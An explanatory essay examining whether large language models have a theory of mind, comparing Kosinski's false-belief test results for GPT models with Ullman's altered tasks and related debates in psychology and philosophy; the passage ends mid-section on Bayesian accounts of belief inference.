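# Do language models have a theory of mind? Kosinski's results and Ullman's altered tasks

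## What a false-belief test measures, and how one answer can support two readings

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict what those others will do. We use it when we see a friend search an empty fridge and explain that she thinks there is milk left. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently they have argued over whether it exists in large language models, programs such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT models had become able to solve the stories psychologists use to test children. Within two weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, showed that small changes to those stories made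 the best of the models fail. Kosinski and Ullman both used the false-belief task, and much of their disagreement is about what that test can show about anyone who takes it.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They left open how accurate or complete the theory had to be.

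Theory of mind is difficult to test for because most beliefs are true. If a character knows where the biscuits are, anyone else who knows can predict where she will look without considering what she believes. A false-belief task prevents this by using a story in which a character believes something that the listener or reader knows to be false, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

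### The two standard tests

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the unexpected transfer task in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes a version in which a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and leaves to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, even though the chocolate is now in the drawer. Many later studies use a simpler version with two dolls, in which Sally puts a marble in one container and leaves, and Anne moves it to another.

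Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced the unexpected contents task in 1987. An experimenter shows the child a crayon box, and the child says it has crayons in it, then opens it and finds candies. The experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The right answer is crayons. Experimenters often also ask about the child's own earlier belief ("Before you looked inside, what did you think was in the box?"). *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) therefore describes the task as covering both other people's false beliefs and changes in one's own.

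Three-year-olds typically fail both tests, and four- and five-year-olds often pass. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies, with 591 conditions, and found that children went from below chance to above chance during the preschool years across countries and versions of the task. A child who guesses between two places is right half the time, but the youngest children do worse than that because they keep naming the place where the chocolate really is. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) describe the same error in children younger than four to five, who report what is actually true when asked what another person thinks.

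### What the answer leaves open

A child who understands belief can still fail a false-belief test, because the test also requires other abilities, which psychologists call auxiliary task demands. Bloom and German (2000) note that the Sally and Anne story requires a child, among other things, to follow the actions of two characters, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Experimenters partly guard against such failures by asking control questions such as "Where is the chocolate really?", and they often exclude children who get those wrong from the results. The meta-analysis is evidence that task demands do not fully explain why younger children fail, since performance still improved with age when experimenters made the tasks easier.

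A right answer is also indirect evidence. If every story in a test ends with a mistaken character, a child could get full marks by always naming the place where the object isn't, without considering what Maxi saw. Kosinski mentions a second shortcut for stories about labelled containers, which is to repeat what the label says if the character reads it.

The remedy is a true-belief control, which changes the false-belief story just enough to make the character's belief correct. Maxi now stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer becomes the drawer, but the rule still gives the cupboard. A child who keeps track of what Maxi believes gets both stories right, while a child who relies on the rule gets only the false-belief story right. The pair is also harder to pass by guessing, since someone who guesses between two places gets both right only a quarter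 of the time. But a control can't detect a short cut that gives the right answer in both versions, and no fixed list of controls covers every short cut that someone might think of later.

### Giving the test to a language model

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. An experimenter can turn this into a psychological test by stopping a story where the next word will give the answer.

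One of Kosinski's stories concerns a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label, but does not open it or look inside. Kosinski then adds one of two unfinished sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of... This serves as a control question, since anyone who has followed the story should answer "popcorn". In the second, Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of... The right answer is now "chocolate", because that is what Sam believes. The word that fills the gap is the diagnostic word. The story contains "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so counting them gives no clue. Kosinski preferred unfinished sentences to open questions because he had hundreds of thousands of responses to score, and people and models can phrase the answer to a question in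 many ways.

A model can continue the same text differently on different runs, and a setting called temperature controls how much it varies. Kosinski recorded the model's answer at the lowest temperature, where it hardly varies, then raised the temperature to 1, collected 1,000 completions and counted how often each diagnostic word appeared. In one true-belief control, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, so she should tell her friend about popcorn. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 produced "popcorn" in 88.5% of completions and "chocolate" in 11.5%. With 1,000 completions, the margin of error is at most about three percentage points. Kosinski also reset the model after every completion so that nothing carried over to the next run, which is impossible with a child. The repeated runs therefore give a finer measurement than a four-year-old's single answer.

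The percentages measure how reliably a model produces the right word, not how it gets there. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) points out that success in people requires setting aside their own knowledge of where the object is and predicting from the character's mental state, while a model's success may have some lower-level explanation.

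Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate the gap with another well-known test. An experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal or child reaches for its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, and they wouldn't have to conclude that the test is worthless for children either.

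Hu and colleagues use the example to separate two standards that researchers often conflate. Under behaviour-matching, a model has theory of mind if its answers match people's, while under computation-matching it must reach those answers by the kind of computation people use. They draw an analogy with a program that multiplies by looking up every product in a stored table. It gives the same results as a person who works them out, so whether it "can multiply" depends on which standard is applied. They argue that much of the disagreement over language models comes from not specifying the standard.

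### Theory-laden observation

Philosophers of science call part of this the theory-ladenness of observation, the thesis that what observers think they see, or count as evidence, depends partly on the theories they already hold. Its classic source is Hanson (1965), *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958. Hanson imagines two astronomers, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, on a hill at dawn. Tycho believes that the sun circles a motionless earth, while Kepler believes that the sun stays put and the earth moves. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east.

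Hanson held that theory is part of seeing from the start, so Tycho and Kepler see different things at dawn. Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a sun at rest. This is the strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that the two men share their data and differ only in how they interpret it. Hanson granted that in one sense they obviously see the same thing, since the same light enters their eyes and each would draw the same bright disc on the same horizon, but he thought the weak form too simple. His main support for the strong form comes from pictures such as the line drawing of a cube that seems to face now up, now down. What the viewer sees changes, even though the lines stay the same and she performs no extra act of interpreting.

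Neither form makes evidence useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives the example of a thermometer. A reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain assumptions about thermometers hold, whether or not the nurse has thought about them. All observation is theory-laden in this sense, and this does no harm if the assumptions are correct. It therefore helps to find out which assumptions a given reading depends on and test them.

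The weak form seems enough for test results from language models. The word "chocolate" on a screen does not switch between two appearances as Hanson's cube does, and two psychologists can agree on how often it appeared while disagreeing about whether it shows theory of mind. Hanson's example of two biologists fits this case better than his example of the astronomers. One biologist regards an amoeba as a one-celled animal, the other as an animal without cells. Hanson says that no experiment decides between them, but that the choice can determine which questions and data each considers significant. Likewise, someone who accepts behaviour-matching will want to know how many stories a model gets right, while someone who insists on computation-matching will be more interested in where it goes wrong.

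Researchers studying animal behaviour had already faced this problem. Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. They took this to mean that she understood what the person wanted, but conceded that the experiment could not by itself exclude other explanations, for instance that she was completing a familiar sequence of events. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed the next twenty years of research. For each kind of study, she asked whether the animals really behave as reported and, if so, whether the behaviour shows theory of mind. On deception, she answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Primates do mislead one another, but they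 could have learned which acts pay off without any notion of what another animal believes. Richard Byrne, who had helped to assemble 253 reports of deception, replied that he and his colleague Andrew Whiten had put forward only 18 of them as evidence of mind-reading. He agreed that all 18 could be explained without it, but only if one accepted implausible explanations. Heyes and Byrne therefore largely agreed about what the animals did, but disagreed about how implausible an explanation could be and still be acceptable. Heyes also faced a factual dispute that data could settle, over her suggestion that chimpanzees touch dye marks on their faces in front of a mirror merely because an anaesthetic is wearing off. Gordon Gallup and Kim Bard rejected this, and Gallup cited a new experiment against it.

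In another reply to Heyes, Steven Green, David Wilson and Siân Evans raised the same doubt about children. They argued that a child could pass the Sally and Anne test by simple association, pointing to the container where the child last saw Sally and the marble together. The usual true-belief control, in which Sally stays and watches the marble move, would not detect this, because she and the marble are last together at the new container, which is also the right answer. To separate association from belief-tracking, a control must have Sally leave before the marble moves and then hear about the move, say by telephone. A child relying on association would still choose the old container, while a child tracking Sally's belief would choose the new one. Kosinski later wrote a control of this sort for his story about the bag, adding a cousin who calls Sam and tells her that it contains popcorn.

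## Kosinski's case: GPT models came to solve false-belief tasks

The cousin's phone call belongs to a later version of Kosinski's test. The first version, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), went online on 4 February 2023 and had almost no true-belief controls. Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he had returned to the tasks that January with the latest GPT releases, and that the models suddenly started getting them right. Over the next 21 months he revised the paper six times, changing the scores, the title and the ages of the children he compared the models with, so any figure cited from the paper needs the date of the version it came from.

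### The first test, February 2023

Research assistants who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 40 stories, 20 with unexpected contents and 20 with an unexpected transfer. He wanted new stories because published ones might have been in the models' training data. Each story came with three unfinished sentences, one about what was actually true and two about what the character believed. Kosinski also reversed every story. For example, a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" became a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it correctly completed all six sentences across both versions.

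Kosinski gave davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, the story of Sam and the popcorn bag, which begins, "Here is a bag filled with popcorn. There is no chocolate in the bag." At the point in the story where Sam has opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" a 100% probability of being the next word. For "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might hint at a mistake, so he added a less direct sentence for the model to complete: Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating ___. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%.

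He then fed the model the story one sentence at a time and measured the probabilities for that last prompt after each sentence. The two words were equally likely, at about 50% each, once the story had mentioned the label and said that Sam had never seen the bag before. After the sentence saying that she could not see inside, "chocolate" rose to about 80%. When Kosinski added a sentence in which she opens the bag and looks inside, "chocolate" fell to almost zero. This last step is a small true-belief control, since a model that merely repeated the label would have kept predicting "chocolate".

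A transfer story gave similar results. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. davinci-003 assigned 98% to "basket", both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look. In a longer version, Mark also moves the cat while John is in the room. The probability that John would look in the basket then dropped to 10%, so the model was not simply naming the place where John last put the cat.

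GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved almost none of the 40 tasks. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model, davinci-001, solved about 30%, as did BLOOM, an openly available model of about the same size. Five-year-olds averaged 43% in the study that Kosinski used for comparison. The next version of the GPT-3 model, davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, which he matched to seven-year-olds. Its successor, davinci-003, solved every transfer task and 85% of the contents tasks, or about 93% overall, which he matched to nine-year-olds.

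Kosinski used published research to match the models' performance to children's ages, and no children took his own tasks. The ages depended on which research he chose. In February he used a 2012 study by Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and Virginia Slaughter. In March he switched to the meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson, and his estimate for davinci-003 fell from the level of a nine-year-old to that of a seven-year-old.

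### The revised test

Kosinski later corrected the stories on reviewers' recommendations and added three true-belief controls to each. In two of the controls for the popcorn bag, Sam knows the label is wrong because she has looked inside (the open-container control) or because her cousin has told her (the informed-protagonist control). These controls resemble changes that Ullman had made to the original stories in February 2023.

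A task now consisted of eight stories: the false-belief story, its three controls, and the reversed version of each. Each story had two unfinished sentences, for a total of 16 per task and 640 in all, and a model failed a task if it got any of the 16 wrong. The August 2023 version, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), already used the eight stories but reported higher scores than the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2024.

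| Version | Stories per task | davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Children Kosinski matched them to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 | about 93% | not tested | nine-year-olds (davinci-003) |
| August 2023 | 8 | 35% | 90% | three-year-olds (davinci-003), seven-year-olds (GPT-4) |
| PNAS, 2024 | 8 | 20% | 75% | six-year-olds (GPT-4) |

ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, scored the same as davinci-003 in both later versions. In the final results, GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks. In February, davinci-003 had done better on the transfer tasks than on the contents tasks.

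Kosinski also measured the effects of the two revisions separately. By his later count, davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original tasks. Correcting the stories lowered this to 60% (24 of 40), so some of the early success had come from flaws in the stories. Adding the controls lowered it to 20%, because davinci-003 got at least one control wrong in 16 of those 24 tasks. GPT-4 fell much less, from 95% to 75%.

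The first headline result therefore did not survive for the model that produced it. Kosinski's case now depends mostly on GPT-4.

### What a score of 75% means

The scoring is strict enough that someone who guesses blindly between two words has a one in 65,536 chance, or (1/2)^16, of solving a task. On the February version, with six sentences, the chance was one in 64.

The rule also makes small differences in accuracy look large. Suppose a model completes each sentence correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. It then solves a task with probability *p*^16. On that assumption, GPT-4, which solved 75% of tasks, had a *p* of about 0.98, and davinci-003, which solved 20%, had a *p* of about 0.90. GPT-4 solved almost four times as many tasks, though its accuracy per sentence was only about eight percentage points higher.

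The errors are not really independent, because the 16 sentences share a container, a character and most of their wording, so a model that gets one wrong is likely to get others wrong. We can still work out a range for GPT-4's accuracy on individual sentences from the published score. GPT-4 failed 10 tasks, so it made at least 10 errors and got at most 630 of the 640 sentences right, or 98.4%. If it got every sentence in those 10 tasks wrong, its accuracy was 75%. The more the errors cluster within the failed tasks, the closer the accuracy is to 75%.

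This makes the comparison with six-year-olds loose. Children who guessed on the usual test would get about half right, while a model that guessed on Kosinski's tasks would score practically zero, so 75% is harder for GPT-4 to reach than for the children. Kosinski made a similar point in February about the multiple versions of each task, and added that the models had no dolls or pictures to help them and had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The lack of dolls seems a weaker point, since language models train on text.

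Six-year-olds might well score below 75% if they had to get all 16 sentences right. Kosinski cites research on the mistakes that children aged four to six make in true-belief stories, which the standard false-belief score leaves out. But we can't infer their score on his test from their score on a different one. The children's percentage also comes from many children who each answered a few questions, while GPT-4's comes from one model on 40 tasks. The comparison with six-year-olds shows that GPT-4's score was respectable, but it doesn't place the model at a stage of child development.

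### Memory, surface cues and language

Memorization is the obvious rival explanation, since the Sally-Anne task appears in many textbooks and websites. The new stories make it unlikely that a model was reciting an answer word for word. A model could still have learned the general plot, in which the character ends up mistaken, but it would then fail the controls. Many of davinci-003's results fit this pattern, but GPT-4's fit it poorly.

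To test whether the model relied only on which words appeared and how often, Kosinski shuffled the words of the popcorn story into 10,000 random orders and gave davinci-003 the three unfinished sentences after each. It completed all three correctly 3% of the time, and 11% of the time for the shuffled story about the cat. Choosing randomly between the two words would have given 12.5%, so the model was not solving the original stories from those cues alone. The test could not rule out cues that depend on word order, because shuffling destroys those too.

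In February Kosinski also argued that either the models have something like theory of mind, or decades of research on children need re-examination. If the models succeed by using some unknown regularity in language, then the psychologists who designed the tests missed it, and children might be using it as well. The red-dot robot that Hu and colleagues describe suggests another possibility, that a test can be good evidence about one kind of test-taker and poor evidence about another, if the second has ways to reach the right answer that the first lacks. Language models, unlike four-year-olds, have been trained on millions of pages in which people act on mistaken beliefs.

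Kosinski argues that a program trained to predict the next word would do better if it could track who believes what, because human writing is full of characters who believe, want and misunderstand things. His example is "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy." To understand it, a reader has to grasp that two people can have different beliefs and that Akasha may not be happy. Training would favour this ability as a by-product, so nobody would need to build it in. Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, reports Kosinski's later version of the argument, that predicting human language requires modelling the psychological processes behind it.

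Kosinski points to other neural networks that developed traits no one designed into them. Models trained to process images learned to count and became subject to human-like optical illusions, and language models picked up arithmetic and translation. He also cites research showing that theory of mind in people correlates with language skill, develops late in those who have had little exposure to language, and involves some of the same brain regions as language.

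These findings make the by-product account plausible, but none of them is about how GPT-4 answers a question about Sam. The evidence from the models is the rise in scores from one release to the next, which Kosinski links to their improving language skills. Size can't fully explain that rise. By the estimates he used, davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003 all had about 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet in February they scored about 30%, 70% and 93%. The difference must have come from how OpenAI trained them, but the scores alone don't show whether the training improved their language skills in general or gave them practice on something closer to the test.

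### A brain made of Chinese rooms

Even a perfect score would leave open whether a model understands anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following written instructions. People outside may think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer that answers by following a program doesn't understand Chinese any more than the person in the room does.

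Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in Searle's room, but thinks the room is the wrong comparison for a neural network. He compares the room to a single neuron, which also takes in signals, follows fixed rules and passes on the result. A brain can understand Chinese even though nobody expects any one of its neurons to.

In his thought experiment, Kosinski replaces each neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny Chinese room, whose operator follows instructions that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. He holds that this replica would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind, although none of the operators does. He then imagines building the replica from scratch. He starts with one room, adds a few million more, connects them in layers as in a language model, and trains them to predict the next word in Chinese texts. With enough training, the network writes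 fluent Chinese and solves false-belief tasks. He keeps adding rooms and machinery until it becomes the perfect replica.

A single room has no theory of mind but the finished replica does, so the ability must appear at some point during construction. Kosinski asks whether it appears before, as or after the network becomes able to solve false-belief tasks, and leaves the answer to the reader.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that simple, rule-following parts rule out a mind, but it is less help in deciding whether GPT-4 has theory of mind. Its first step assumes that the replica understands, which Searle would deny. Someone who accepts that step can still require a system to match the brain's computation. The replica meets that standard because it copies the brain's computation neuron by neuron, while a language model has only been shown to give many of the same answers as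 people. The thought experiment doesn't show how differently from the brain a system can work and still have theory of mind.

For practical purposes, Kosinski leans towards the view that matching human behaviour is what matters. He cites Alan Turing's remark that we don't normally argue about whether other people think, but follow a "polite convention" that everyone does. A machine that can track what people believe will be better at advising and deceiving them, whether or not it really has theory of mind. Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he does not claim GPT is conscious or has goals.

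### How the claim changed, and a reply in PNAS

Kosinski became more careful over successive versions of his paper, but he did not withdraw the idea that theory of mind (ToM) may have emerged in language models. The title went from "may have spontaneously emerged" in February 2023 to "might have" in August, and then to the neutral *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The wording inside the paper changed less consistently. In the February abstract, Kosinski already wrote of a "ToM-like ability", but in the introduction to the same version he wrote that the results suggested that recent models possess theory of mind itself. In the PNAS abstract, he calls it an "intriguing possibility" that a "ToM-like ability" emerged as an "unintended by-product" of better language skills. Yet in the preprint he updated on 4 November 2024, days after PNAS published the paper online,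 he kept the stronger wording that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged".

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter published in PNAS in July 2025, Pang, Pang and colleagues call Kosinski's study important but think it premature to attribute theory of mind to language models. They draw on animal research, where Morgan's canon is a traditional rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. They concede that the rule may lack justification, but say that ignoring simple association is also a mistake. People with theory of mind wrote the training texts and supplied the feedback that developers use to adjust the models, so a model might pass false-belief tasks by picking up patterns those people left behind.

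Pang and colleagues disagree with Kosinski most clearly about the sudden rise in scores. Kosinski saw no sign that anyone had engineered the ability, and concluded that it had probably emerged by itself. Pang and colleagues think the jump makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve such tasks. They give no direct evidence of this, and a by-product of general training could also appear suddenly. But they predict that a model trained on the tasks would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none whenever a story follows the familiar pattern, even when, for instance, the container is transparent. Such errors would support their explanation. They also ask for tasks with radically different patterns, because changing the names and objects in an old plot is not enough.

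Kosinski's controls partly meet this request. The drop in davinci-003's score from 60% to 20% is roughly what Pang and colleagues would predict, though the model could also have failed a task by wrongly answering a question about what was really in the bag. GPT-4's smaller drop fits their account less well, but the controls still follow the outline of the original stories. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply. Ullman had already tried the transparent container on davinci-003 in February 2023.

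## Ullman's case: small changes to the tasks break the result

The transparent container was one of eight changes Ullman (2023) made to Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took the two stories Kosinski had used as worked examples, Sam's popcorn bag and John's cat, and altered each in four ways. He kept Kosinski's method but tested only davinci-003, because it had scored highest and he expected weaker models to fail wherever it did.

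### Eight altered stories

Each alteration changes what the character should believe but leaves most of the story unchanged. In the transparent version, the bag is made of clear plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam reads the label, as before, but she can also see the popcorn. davinci-003 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of", compared with 99% in the original story.

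The table's last column gives results for Kosinski's less direct prompts, which are about what Sam loves eating or where a character will look for the cat.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Wrong answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Same wrong answer, less direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | anything but chocolate | chocolate, 98% | 78% |
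| A friend Sam trusts has told her the bag contains popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% | 63% |
| The box is transparent and a glass chest replaces the basket | box | chest, 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | basket, 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% | 94% |
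| The prompt is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% | 54% |

In the last alteration, which adds the least to the story, John and Mark both come back to the room, and the model has to complete a sentence about Mark, who put the cat in the box. Ullman suggests that davinci-003 may have picked up a pattern from Sally-Anne stories in its training text, where people look for things in their old location, and applied it to the wrong man.

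That can't be the whole explanation. In Kosinski's test, the model adjusted when a character watched the move or opened the bag, so it did not treat every character as mistaken. In Ullman's tasks, it did not adjust when a character heard the truth from a friend or had packed the bag herself. Davinci-003 may have learned a few common signs that a character knows something, but not how people's beliefs generally depend on what they see, hear or do.

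The results for the less direct prompts are more mixed. The model still gave the wrong answer a higher probability in seven of the eight stories, though only narrowly in the story about Mark. The exception was the transparent-bag story, where it gave 58% to the correct answer, "popcorn", and 36% to "chocolate". Ullman had at first reported the opposite result, which he traced to a double space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, "chocolate" led by 53% to 39%. Because a stray space changed the answer, this story is poor evidence either that the model understands or that it makes a consistent mistake.

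The 58% also does not show that the word "transparent" affected davinci-003's answer. To make the bag transparent, Ullman also had to delete the sentence saying that Sam cannot see inside. In Kosinski's sentence-by-sentence test, that sentence had put "chocolate" clearly ahead, so deleting it might have produced most of the change.

Some of the wording is questionable too. If Sam cannot read and cannot see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn either, so the model's answer can only be judged on whether it avoids "chocolate". All four cat stories also keep some form of Kosinski's closing sentence, "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." This is harmless when the containers are transparent, since John can see where the cat is without knowing how it got there. In the phone-call story, it nearly contradicts the rest of the story, because John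 has heard what Mark is about to do and believes him. "Box" is still the better answer, but the closing sentence points a reader towards "basket". Even without the phone-call story and the one in which Sam cannot read, six alterations remain, and in all of them the model gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 87% on the direct prompt.

### One failure against many successes

Kosinski reported successes on most of 40 tasks, so a defender of his result could dismiss eight failures as outliers. Ullman replies with an example from arithmetic. Suppose someone says that a machine has learned to multiply. It correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, so its average score is above 99%. But a general method of multiplication would also work on larger numbers, so the single failure suggests that the machine memorised the easy answers.

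Alison Gopnik, one of the first psychologists to study theory of mind in children, made a similar comparison in Whang's (2023) *New York Times* article, *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* She said she had read enough about general relativity to know the words, but would be stumped if asked to make a new prediction, because she doesn't really have the theory in her head.

The multiplication argument works only if the failed question requires nothing beyond the method being tested. People who know long multiplication sometimes get 213 × 261 wrong because they lose track of a digit. Most of Ullman's alterations look easy by comparison, and a question about Mark seems no harder than one about John. But Ullman did not give the altered stories to people, so his assumption that anyone with theory of mind would find them trivial needs testing.

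### Where to start from

Ullman also argues that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, rather than treat both possibilities as equally likely. His reason is that people are quick to see minds where there are none, just as they see faces in clouds. Whang reports Ullman's main example, a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving. Nearly everyone described the shapes as people, including one participant who wrote of young lovers and called the first triangle "the villain".

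This bias is a bigger problem for someone chatting with a model than for someone counting its answers. Kosinski's percentages would be the same whatever he felt about davinci-003, but the bias could still affect how he interpreted them. After completing the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate", davinci-003 added that Sam was mistaken and should have looked inside the bag. Kosinski took this as a sign that the model understood where her error came from, though a reader would also easily see a mind in text like this.

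The bias is a good reason to demand more controls, but it doesn't determine how many are enough. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran more than 1,000 theory-of-mind tests and told Whang that the most advanced models passed only about 70%. He added that even 95% would not be evidence of real theory of mind. If no score can count in a model's favour, a low score can't add much to the case against it, and settling the dispute requires something other than scores.

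Ullman believes that machines could in principle have any human mental ability, including theory of mind, but he doubts that more text alone will produce it. He would prefer to combine language models with programs that explicitly represent what people believe and want.

### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman denied that the models pass. But he expected later models to solve his altered stories too, so he also disputed that passing would leave only these two possibilities.

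The dilemma assumes that a test valid for one kind of test-taker is valid for every kind. Ullman rejects this because we judge minds by what probably produced their answers as well as by the answers. If a motion sensor triggers a recording that wishes us a nice day, we can ignore it without being rude, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge list of sensible conversations. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block denied that it had any intelligence of its own.

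Children have had far less language input than a language model, and there is reason to think they are built differently. So a model may well pass the false-belief task by using a shortcut that takes billions of words to learn, but a four-year-old is very unlikely to do so. A psychologist can therefore trust the task with children but not with GPT-4, without contradiction.

Researchers can test Kosinski's suggestion that people might be using the same shortcuts. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes an experiment by Trott and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to measure how strongly the wording of a false-belief story predicts each possible answer. If these predictions fully explained people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what the character knew still affected people's answers after accounting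 for the predictions, people would have to be drawing on something else as well. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 struggled to match or explain what people did. This result isn't conclusive, since a stronger model might capture regularities that GPT-3 missed, but it gives psychologists little reason yet to stop using the test on people.

### Kosinski's replies

In his revised paper, Kosinski objects that Ullman's evidence is anecdotal because Ullman chose two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight variants that davinci-003 failed. He argues that a few failures do not show that a model can solve no tasks, or what proportion it can solve, just as a few white swans do not show that there are no black ones.

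He is right about the ratio. Ullman had good reason to use those two stories, since Kosinski had presented them in detail. But Ullman chose the alterations, and he writes that he did not report every case he tried, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the eight failures. Kosinski's controls later provided something close to a failure rate. Davinci-003's score fell steeply, which supported Ullman about the model he had tested, while GPT-4's score fell much less.

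Kosinski adds that no study, however well designed, can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, because failing to find an ability doesn't show that it is absent. That is true, but Ullman's answer to whether theory of mind had emerged was only "Probably not." A model's failures can make it less likely that the model has theory of mind without disproving it. How much less likely depends on how often someone who has theory of mind would fail the same stories.

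Kosinski's remaining objection is that a model can fail for an irrelevant reason. He recalls an intelligence-test item that poor children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, davinci-003 may not have understood what "transparent" implies, which could explain its answers about the clear bag and the glass chest. Ullman himself allows that the model may have failed the task with the cat sitting on the box because it misunderstood spatial relations, not because it lacked a theory of mind. But transparency has nothing to do with the trusted friend, the label Sam wrote or the question about Mark. Kosinski would need a separate explanation for each of these, and the more explanations he needs, the more likely it is that the failures have a common cause.

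Whether Kosinski's replies succeed overall depends on which claim he is defending. In the revised paper, he allows that memory, chance or unknown language patterns probably explain some of the right answers, and raises the possibility "that some of the tasks were solved by tracking the protagonists' mental states". Failures on other tasks can't refute that possibility, however many there are. But a few well-chosen failures do count against the claim Ullman is attacking, which is that the model has a general method that works whether a character learns the truth by looking, by listening or by having done the thing herself.

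So Kosinski and Ullman could both be right about davinci-003. It may have tracked Sam's belief in the original story without having a general method for tracking beliefs. This weaker claim is consistent with Ullman's experiment, but it is much less interesting than the first headline, because a system that can track beliefs only in familiar plots has at most a fragment of theory of mind.

Kosinski does offer one piece of evidence for a more general ability. Across the 11 models he tested, scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and he suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, lies behind both. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the small models failed everything, which by itself raises the correlation. Newer models were also better at most language tasks, so scores in reading comprehension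 and arithmetic might well have risen together too.

### From answers to methods

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, recast this disagreement as one between behaviour-matching and computation-matching. A person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* from it by some computation *f*, so that *f*(*A*) = *M*. Given the same action, a language model uses its own computation *f′* to reach an answer *M′*. Behaviour-matching requires only that the model reach the same answer as the person (*M′* = *M*), while computation-matching requires that it use the same computation (*f′* = *f*).

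Some psychologists use "theory of mind" for something narrower still, a particular kind of *f*. On their account, people carry a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and run it backwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives one version:

P(*M* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*)

Someone who sees John walk to the basket considers how likely he would be to walk there if he thought the cat was there, and how likely he was to think that in the first place. Her confidence that he thinks the cat is there is proportional to the product of these two probabilities.

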